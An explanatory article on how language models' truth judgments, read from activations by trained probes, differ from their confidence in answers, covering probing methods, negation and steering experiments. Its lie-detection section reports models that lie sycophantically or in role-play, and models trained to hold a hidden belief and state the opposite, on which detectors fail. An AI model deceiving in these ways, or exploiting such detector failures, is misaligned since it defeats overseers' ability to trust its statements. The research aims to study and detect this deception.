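# Statement-level truth judgments and token-level factual confidence in language models

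## How does judging a statement differ from being confident in an answer?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. There are two ways to test what a model has learned about a fact, such as the capital of France. One is to give it a finished statement, "Paris is the capital of France", and look for a score of how true the model judges it to be. This score is a truth judgment. The other is to give it an unfinished text, "The capital of France is", and measure the probability it assigns to "Paris" as the continuation. This probability is answer confidence. Both should be high for such a familiar fact, and either could be used as a measure of what the model "knows", but they are different mathematical objects and would have different values even in a model that never made a mistake.

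### From text to probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The name "DEEPSEEK", to take an example from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The architecture behind most current language models is the transformer, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in a way that makes its inner states easy to talk about. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then works on these vectors. Within a layer, an attention part moves information from one token position to another, and a second part, the MLP, processes each position by itself. Both take their input from the vector at a position and add their result back to it. This running vector is the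 residual stream. Because every change to it is an addition, its value after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the original embedding and $u_k$ is whatever layer $k$ contributed. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers.

After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix that converts the final vector into one raw score $z_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into the next-token distribution:

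$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. To generate text, we pick a token from this distribution, append it to $x$ and run the model again.

Since all layers write into the same residual stream, one can also apply the output head to $h_\ell$ from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a vocabulary readout of that layer, also called early exit or the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that such readouts tend to converge smoothly on the final distribution, with each layer predicting the text slightly better than the one before. The paper also found this untuned method unreliable, with implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and notes that features may change form from layer to layer. An answer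 missing from a middle layer's readout may therefore still be present in the vector, in a form the output head cannot decode.

A probe starts from the same vector and replaces the output head with a small classifier that researchers train themselves. They run a large number of labeled statements through the model, save the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

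$$\text{probe}(s) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell(s) + b)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the vector at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, where the model has the complete statement behind it. A probe that works shows that one can recover the label from the vector. As Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance*, it does not show that the model makes any use of that information.

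### Two functions, one budget

Liu and colleagues compare querying a language model with probing it. Querying ranks answers $a$ to a question $q$ by $p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid q)$. The probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, so a higher probability for one answer leaves less for the others. Probing trains a classifier for $p_{\text{probe}}(\text{correct} \mid h([q,a]))$, where $h([q,a])$ is the model's internal vector for the question and answer together. Here the answer is part of the input and the only outcomes are "correct" and "not correct", so the score for one answer doesn't limit the score for another.

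Suppose a model that makes no arithmetic errors continues the text "A prime number below 10 is". If it divides probability evenly among the four correct answers, 2, 3, 5 and 7 each get about 0.25. Yet all four completed statements are true, so each should get a truth score near 1. Further training could not close this gap, because raising the probability of 7 toward 1 would lower the probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 toward 0.

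An answer confidence of 0.25 is also ambiguous. A model might put 0.25 on each of four arithmetic answers because all four are correct, or on each of four cities because it has no information about which is a country's capital. Only in the second case should the truth scores also be 0.25. Ranking facts by answer confidence would put a pure guess on a yes/no question, at 0.5, above four arithmetic statements that the model gets exactly right.

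Let $b(a)$ be the probability that answer $a$ is correct, given the model's information. The sum of $b$ over all candidate answers is the expected number of correct answers, which is 1 for the capital question and 4 for the primes question. Answer confidence, by contrast, sums to 1 for every question.

When a question has many correct answers, a model can also seem to know more than it does. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and used the share of correct answers among many samples as the standard. In a footnote, they credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example that complicates this standard. If asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers from that range at random will be right about three times in four, which looks like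 knowledge even though its confidence in any single answer is 0.01.

A probability cutoff can still turn a generator into a judge of statements, and Kalai and colleagues use one in a proof. For each prompt $c$, they divide the plausible responses into a valid set $V_c$ and an error set $E_c$. With a single prompt, their classifier accepts a response when the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|E_c|$, one over the number of wrong responses. If the candidates in the prime example are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, five are wrong, so the cutoff is 0.2 and the four primes pass at 0.25 each. If the same flawless model is instead asked for a number from 1 to 9 that is *not* prime, it gives each of the five right answers a probability of 0.2. Four answers are now wrong, so the cutoff rises to 0.25 and the classifier rejects every true statement.

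Their theorem leaves room for this. It reads

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of wrong responses that the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the cutoff classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and wrong responses ("is it valid?"), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the cutoff. For the non-primes the classifier errs half the time, the fraction is 5/4, and the right-hand side comes to −0.25, which constrains nothing. For birthdays the valid responses are one date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates. The fraction nearly vanishes, and poor classification then guarantees poor generation. So the link between the two abilities is tight where right answers are scarce, and loose where they are plentiful.

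Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when it chose among lettered options. Of the options it gave a 70 percent probability, roughly 70 percent were right. They note that this requires only comparing the options with each other. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model also had to judge whether any of the other options was right, and both its accuracy and its calibration dropped sharply. Part of the drop probably comes from a bias against that phrase, since the same model did well when they showed it one answer at a time and asked whether that answer was true or false.

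### Wordings and length

A language model divides probability among different wordings of one answer, as well as among different answers such as the prime numbers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "Bathtub", which is not an option but is correct and more common than "Whirlpool bath". This lowers the probability of "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may score higher. In another example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. A sound judgment of whether the answer is true would hardly change between the two wordings.

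*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts a number on the loss. If $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings of answer $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, the competition is the sum over the listed answers of

$$P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)$$

In principle, the fix is to add up the probabilities of all wordings of each answer before comparing answers, but nobody can list them all. According to the paper, this does not matter if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, because competition between wordings then cannot change which option wins. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent.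 The model was the same in both runs, so accuracy based on raw answer probability can badly understate what a model is able to distinguish. Neither method solves the prime-number problem, because 2 and 7 are different answers rather than different wordings of the same answer.

Length adds a distortion of its own. A model's probability for an answer of $n$ tokens is a product,

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

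and every factor is at most 1. A one-token answer at 0.5 beats a four-token answer whose tokens each get 0.8, since $0.8^4$ is about 0.41. The usual correction takes the $n$-th root, which gives 0.8 against 0.5 and reverses the order. Holtzman and colleagues found no rule that holds across tasks: for the largest GPT-3, averaging over tokens raised accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 percent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, and lowered it from 73.5 to 67.0 on the easy part of the ARC science exam. The corrected numbers also no longer sum to one, so they are not a distribution over answers any more, and nothing in the correction makes them a score for truth.

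### When the two coincide

The distinction disappears for some questions, such as a person's birthday in the fixed form DD-MM. Exactly one date is right and there is one way to write it, so $b$ sums to 1 and can serve as the distribution over answers. If the model draws its answer in proportion to $b$, then answer confidence and truth score are the same number for every date. Both are about 1/365 for each date when the model has no information on the person, and close to 1 for the right date when the person is Einstein. Researchers who want to compare the two measurements fairly look for questions of roughly this kind. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses relations such as a book's author or a person's spouse, because the answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. It still has to allow for different wordings, since a model should count both "NYC" and "New York City"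 as correct.

The condition on the generator is harder to meet than the conditions on the question. Pretraining fits a model to text as people write it, and Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. A model that continues a novel should often assign a false sentence a higher probability than a true one. Even without error or fiction, common associations can make a false continuation more probable than a true one. Marks and Tegmark report that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country.

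A generator that aims only at correct answers need not match $b$ either. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", the best policy is always to output the most likely date with probability 1, even when $b$ for that date is 0.3. The top-ranked answer then agrees with the truth scores, but its probability is too high. Something like this happens after reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards preferred responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly calibrated after this stage, and that flattening the output distribution with a single temperature setting largely fixed the problem. Flattening doesn't change the order of the options, so the order was evidently still largely reliable on those tasks.

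### Four measurements

Kadavath's true/false format gets a truth judgment from a next-token distribution. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the "True" option. This is querying, since it needs only output probabilities, but the proposed answer is now part of the input. The format also meets two of the conditions for coincidence by construction, because one of the two options is right and each has a single short label. Whether the model uses the labels well remains uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues found that when models judged their own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 percent, and that adding examples improved the calibration.

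*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) uses the term P(True) more broadly, for any estimate that a statement is true, including one from a probe. The table uses the narrower sense.

| Measurement | Input | Output | Quantity it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer | Question or unfinished sentence, plus a candidate answer | Product of the answer's token probabilities, sometimes length-corrected | Answer confidence |
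| Probability of a whole sentence | Finished statement | Average log-probability of all its tokens | Truth judgment, by way of how expected the text is |
| P(True) | Question and proposed answer, with the options "True" and "False" | Probability of the "True" option | Truth judgment, from output probabilities |
| Probe score | Residual stream at the end of a finished statement or answer | Number between 0 and 1 from a trained classifier | Truth judgment, from activations |

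The probability of a whole sentence is the least suited to its purpose, because it depends on the phrasing as much as on the claim. Mahaut and colleagues compared it with a probe and with the probability of "Yes" after a prompt asking whether the statement was true. They used 13,600 statements, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France" and a false version naming another country. Across eight models, the probe scored 0.3 higher on average than sentence probability in the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. It scored at least 0.1 higher than the prompted "Yes" in every model. Only the probe was trained on labeled examples, so we can't conclude from the ranking alone that the methods measure different things.

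Real questions and models only partly meet the conditions under which judging a statement true and being confident in an answer would coincide. It is therefore unclear whether a probe that separates true statements from false ones detects truth or something that usually accompanies it, and what to conclude when the probe favors an answer the model never produces. It is also unclear whether contrastive decoding, which picks tokens by comparing a late layer's distribution with an earlier one's, uses the information a truth probe recovers or only changes the relative probabilities of competing answers.

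## How is a truth judgment read from a model's activations?

A probe score depends on the language model, the labeled statements researchers choose, the layer and token position at which they save the residual stream, and the rule they use to turn the saved vectors into a direction. One model can therefore yield several candidate truth directions, and much of the dispute over probing since 2022 has been about which of them, if any, represents truth.

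### Three ways to find a direction

Let $x$ be the vector saved at the end of a labeled statement, minus the average over all the statements, so that the data are centered on zero. The simplest probe is then the mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark. It takes the average $\mu^+$ of the true statements' vectors and the average $\mu^-$ of the false ones, and uses the difference as the truth direction:

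$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\text{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}} \cdot x)$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ lies along the line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, a direction that can be computed without optimization.

Logistic regression instead fits the weights $w$ to the training labels. This usually classifies similar data better, but $w$ may point away from the direction along which the model represents truth. In a made-up two-dimensional example, true statements have the vector $(1,0) + c\,(1,1)$ and false ones $(-1,0) + c\,(1,1)$, where $c$ is an unrelated property, such as how common the subject is, that varies evenly between −5 and 5. The mass-mean direction is $(2,0)$, which is the step from a false statement to its true counterpart. It classifies badly because the first coordinate depends more on $c$ than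 on truth. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1,-1)$, along which every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. But adding $(1,-1)$ to a false statement's vector changes the unrelated property as well as the truth value, lowering $c$ by 1.

Marks and Tegmark therefore use a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^T \Sigma^{-1} x)$, when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, measured around each class's average. They prove that the corrected direction is the one logistic regression would find if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

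Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced, needs no truth labels at all. They write each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and save a vector for each version. From the "Yes" vectors they subtract the average "Yes" vector, and from the "No" vectors the average "No" vector, so that the probe cannot just detect which word ends the text. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's scores for the two versions, training minimizes the average of

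$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the scores to add up to 1. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the method does not determine which end of its direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

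Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own output probabilities, adjusted to split the answers evenly between the two options, reached 67.2 percent, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

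The method's weakness is that any property found in only one version of each question can satisfy the formula as well as truth does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that, even after the subtraction, the next most salient feature need not be the knowledge one is looking for.

### What Marks and Tegmark tested

By 2023, researchers had several probes that could separate true statements from false ones, but little evidence about what the probes were detecting. Marks and Tegmark tried to find out for the LLaMA-2 models, using simple, unambiguous statements. Their main datasets place cities in countries, translate Spanish words, and compare number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Others negate the city and Spanish statements with "not" ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), or join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the false city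 statements, each country appears about as often as it does in the true ones, so the country alone doesn't predict the label. In the "and" statements, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. They reserved messier datasets from earlier work, one with almost 32,000 statements, for testing.

They define truth as the factuality of a declarative sentence. They explicitly exclude correct question answering, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense. They also exclude writing a falsehood on request. Their results are therefore about judging statements and do not directly show how a model picks an answer. The authors concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "widely believed", because all the statements are uncontroversial.

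To find out where the model keeps the relevant information, they used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The prompt contains two labeled statements, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved every residual stream vector. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the vector at a single position and layer with the saved one, and recorded

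$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

In LLaMA-2-13B, the replacement made a large difference in three places. The first was over the tokens of the city's name, where the vector probably represents the city itself. The second was over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it. The third was at the end of the prompt, in late layers, where the output head already decodes the vector into words like "true". The second place comes several tokens after the city's name but before the model chooses a label. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the vectors there store whether the statement is true, and trained their probes on them. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, this pattern appeared for the city statements but not for the Spanish ones.

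In the two larger models, probes trained at this position only on number comparisons, with both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translation statements correctly. A shared topic or template can't easily explain this, because number words and Spanish vocabulary have almost nothing in common on the surface. Probes transferred better in larger models and when they were trained on statements together with their opposites.

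### The steering test

To test whether the model uses what a probe detects, Marks and Tegmark changed the vector at the end of a statement and checked how the model labeled it. They scaled each probe's direction $\theta$ so that adding it to the average false statement's vector would give the same probe score as the average true statement. They then showed the model two labeled Spanish translations and a third without a label, adding $\theta$ if the third was false and subtracting it if the third was true.

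Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with a superscript for true ($+$) or false ($-$) statements and a star for runs with the change. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) of turning false into true is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

and the formula for the other direction swaps the signs. If $PD$ is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding $\theta$ lifts the false ones to 0.45, the NIE is 0.85/1.0 = 0.85. A value of 0 means that the change did nothing. A value of 1 means that the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real truths.

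| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
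| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

None of these probes was trained on Spanish statements. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction has by far the largest effect, even though all three kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements about equally well. This fits the two-dimensional example above, where the better classifier points in the worse direction. In the 70B model, the mass-mean advantage mostly disappears. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the 13B model's mass-mean probe more accurate on the Spanish test but reduced its false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

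The effect is on the tokens "TRUE" and "FALSE", so the test shows that the model uses the direction when a prompt requires a label, but not whether it uses the direction when it produces an answer. In the Spanish statements, truth is also strongly correlated with how probable the text is, so part of the effect could come from a direction that represents probable text.

### The word "not"

Early probes failed most plainly on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small four-layer neural network, on the activations of LLaMA 30b. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on unseen scientific facts. It classified 81 to 83 percent of them correctly, depending on the LLaMA layer used. On the same kind of facts with "not" inserted, accuracy dropped to between 37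 and 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even after they added the affirmative facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data, accuracy did not exceed 60 percent. They concluded that the probe had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but stops doing so when the sentences change slightly.

On negated statements, a probe for truth would score about 82 percent, while a probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18 percent, because it would be wrong wherever it was right on the original statement. The actual result is odd because it lies between the two, as if the probe had picked up a mixture of both signals.

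Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed just such a mixture. They describe the vector of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

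With this formula we can work out what happens to a mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements. Its direction is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements the difference between the true and false averages is $2(t_G - t_P)$, and the dot product of the two is

$$4\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

If both directions are equally strong, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, which explains why the negated city statements were so useful to Marks and Tegmark.

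Bürger and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B with statements on six topics. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores along $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The two directions accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation related to truth, but only about 10 percent of all variation in the vectors. Even for simple statements about cities, true and false ones were still separable after the researchers removed both directions, by features that did not carry over to other topics.

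The paper's probe, TTPD, computes a statement's position along $t_G$ and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to those two numbers. It was correct 93.9 percent of the time on topics absent from training. Plain logistic regression was correct 94.6 percent of the time once its training data included negated statements, so the high accuracy came mostly from the choice of training statements.

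Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, in models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. But they examined only one layer per model and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance level. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes from early layers of an 8B Llama reverse the truth labels of negations, while probes from its middle layers classify them well, so a failure at a single layer does not prove that the model has no general truth direction.

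The objection from negation is therefore much weaker for simple facts and capable models. Levinstein and Herrmann were right that the 2023 probes had not isolated truth, but their result did not show that models lack a representation of it.

### Compound statements and answers to questions

Probes trained on data that includes negations also work on some logical combinations that were not in the training data. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes beat chance on every "and" and "or" dataset, although "or" was clearly harder on three of the six topics. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, probes on statements about animals had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights. This means the probe can't be building the distinction from the words in the sentence alone.

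The same team then applied probes trained on statements to questions with answers, which Marks and Tegmark had ruled out of scope. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Mixing wrong answers into the worked examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference, so the score seems to reflect the last question and answer rather than the whole text.

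In one test, researchers drew 20 answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B and discarded those with a probe score of 0.5 or less. This left 80.3 percent of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3 to 64.1 percent. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93 percent of the right answers and about 65 percent of the wrong ones. The probe therefore does transfer from statements to answers, but it is a weak filter because it lets through most wrong answers.

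Other evidence on generated text is less favorable. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on sentences that a language model had generated from TriviaQA, and judged it too inaccurate for practical use. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes truth directions as context-sensitive, because a premise placed before a statement can change the statement's score.

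### True, false and neither

All the probes described so far have two outcomes, true and false. A model that has never encountered a city has no basis for judging a statement about it, yet the probe must still score the statement on the same true-false scale. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions in earlier work: that two outcomes are enough, that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal always sits at the last token.

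The study that introduced the sAwMIL method tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. It also used invented names to create statements a model could know nothing about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." sAwMIL examines every token of a statement. It trains three classifiers, each of which separates one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and combines their outputs into three probabilities. For the older two-way probes, the study added a rule that assigns "neither" when the evidence does not single out one of the two labels.

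Those older probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. In some settings they did worse than asking the model a multiple-choice question about the statement, though the answers to those questions were strongly biased toward one label. The three-way probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to other topics. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, which the researchers take as evidence that models do not encode falsehood as the reverse of truth.

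That last inference needs care for two reasons. First, giving "neither" statements their own location is enough to stop the "true" and "false" directions from being opposites. If the averages of the three classes form an equilateral triangle, the direction that separates "true" from the rest and the direction that separates "false" from the rest meet at 120 degrees. Their cosine similarity is −0.5, whereas exact opposites would give −1. Second, every "neither" statement contains made-up names, so a classifier could partly be detecting strange names. The researchers say that these stand-ins need further validation. Despite both concerns, a two-way score near 0.5 does not reliably identify statements outside the model's knowledge, and a score near 0 or 1 does not guarantee that a statement is within it.

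Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also ran a steering test that comes closer to measuring answer confidence than the 2023 test. They changed the vector at the end of the unfinished text "The city of Riga is in" and measured how much the log-probability of the correct continuation shifted compared with random tokens of the same length. Their "normalized interaction effect" is the size of that extra shift in units of statistical noise. It was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for TTPD and only 0.155 for the mass-mean direction. These values can't be compared with Marks and Tegmark's measure, which is also abbreviated NIE but uses a different scale. Because the measure from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad drops the sign, it shows that a truth direction affects the correct answer differently from random words, but not that pushing toward "true" makes the correct answer more likely.

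### From true statements to lies

A further goal of several of the 2023 and 2024 papers was to detect when a model asserts something it represents as false. The basic finding about simple facts has held up in newer models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a Marks-Tegmark probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format, where it reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transfer well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths but fail on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper proposes that models have both general and narrow truth directions. This would explain why transfer succeeds in some cases and fails in others, and it makes the phrase "the truth direction" misleading.

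Lie detection has been less successful. Bürger and colleagues reported that TTPD was 94 percent accurate on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play. Each of their 26 scenarios had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, so the prompt may have helped TTPD identify the lies. Two years later, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger coauthored, tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the same character gave both right and wrong answers.

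Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lie detectors on 31 models and found that they work better on more capable models when a prompt induces the lie. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. It is also unclear whether a probe works better than asking the model directly. In lie-detection tests by Anthropic, asking the model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method the researchers found was to ask a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty the same question, which raised the average to 0.88.

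## Does the probe detect truth or merely probable text?

True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. After "The city of Paris is in", a competent language model gives "France" a far higher probability than "Japan", so a probe that measured only how probable a sentence is would classify most simple statements correctly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that style, topic and frequency also correlate with truth in natural text.

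If probes worked this way, truth judgment and answer confidence would be one quantity measured in two places. The log-probability of a statement $s$ with the prefix $x$, the answer $a$ and a final period is

$$\log P(s) = \log P(x) + \log P(a \mid x) + \log P(\text{"."} \mid x, a)$$

If two statements differ only in the answer, the text before the answer has the same probability in both, and the probability of the text after it should vary little. Ranking the statements by the probability of the whole sentence therefore amounts to ranking them by the model's confidence in the answer.

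### When the true sentence is the improbable one

Researchers need statements that are probable but false or improbable but true to separate truth from probability. Negation can produce such statements. For example, LLaMA-2-70B still favors "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. A plausible reason is that people seldom write that Paris is not in Japan, so the country most closely associated with the city remains the best guess.

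Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The last column of the table gives the estimated accuracy of a probe that uses only this log-probability. The estimate assumes that half the statements are true, that log-probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and that the cutoff lies midway between the class averages. The accuracy is then $\Phi\left(r/\sqrt{1-r^2}\right)$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

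| Statements | Correlation of truth and log-probability | Estimated accuracy of a pure probability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 3% |

A probe that detects probable text would be almost indistinguishable from a truth probe if tested only on affirmative statements, but it would be wrong about most negated ones.

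The opposite signs are a second reason that negated statements are useful as training data. If the city statements and their negations are equally numerous and their log-probabilities have the same average and spread, the correlation in the combined set is the mean of 0.85 and −0.63, or 0.11. Log-probability then barely predicts the label, so the probe must rely on something else. Marks and Tegmark report that adding the negated cities improved generalization mainly because the probes did better on negated Spanish statements, where a probability probe should do worst.

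Their more striking transfer result, from number comparisons to Spanish translations, is weaker evidence on this point. The affirmative Spanish statements have the highest correlation of all, so a probability probe would pass that test too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result against a classifier given only the wording of the statements. The classifier was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the published probes on the 13B and 70B models. Shared wording therefore can't explain the transfer, but probability still could, because the classifier had no access to the probabilities the language model assigns.

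The answer also depends on the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it. They suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, and that later layers represent a more abstract concept. The reversal on negations that Poulis and colleagues observed in an 8B Llama fits this account. It was almost complete in layers 4 to 10, where probes were still nearly perfect on affirmative statements. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, and the direction that does not flip accounted for about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the second was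 dominant. An early-layer probe with near-perfect accuracy may therefore measure association, which is hard to distinguish from probability for these sentences.

### Probes trained on probable text

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes directly on probability. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens with no prompt, and made the last token of each either the most probable one or the 100th most probable. One text is a blurb for a market report on knitted sweaters, and another is a programmer's question about the Django web framework. Such texts are not factual claims, so this dataset, called "likely", labels them by probability rather than truth.

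Probes trained on it were accurate on some true/false datasets, such as the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The table above shows this pattern. The authors conclude that the models linearly represent information about truth that goes beyond how plausible the text is.

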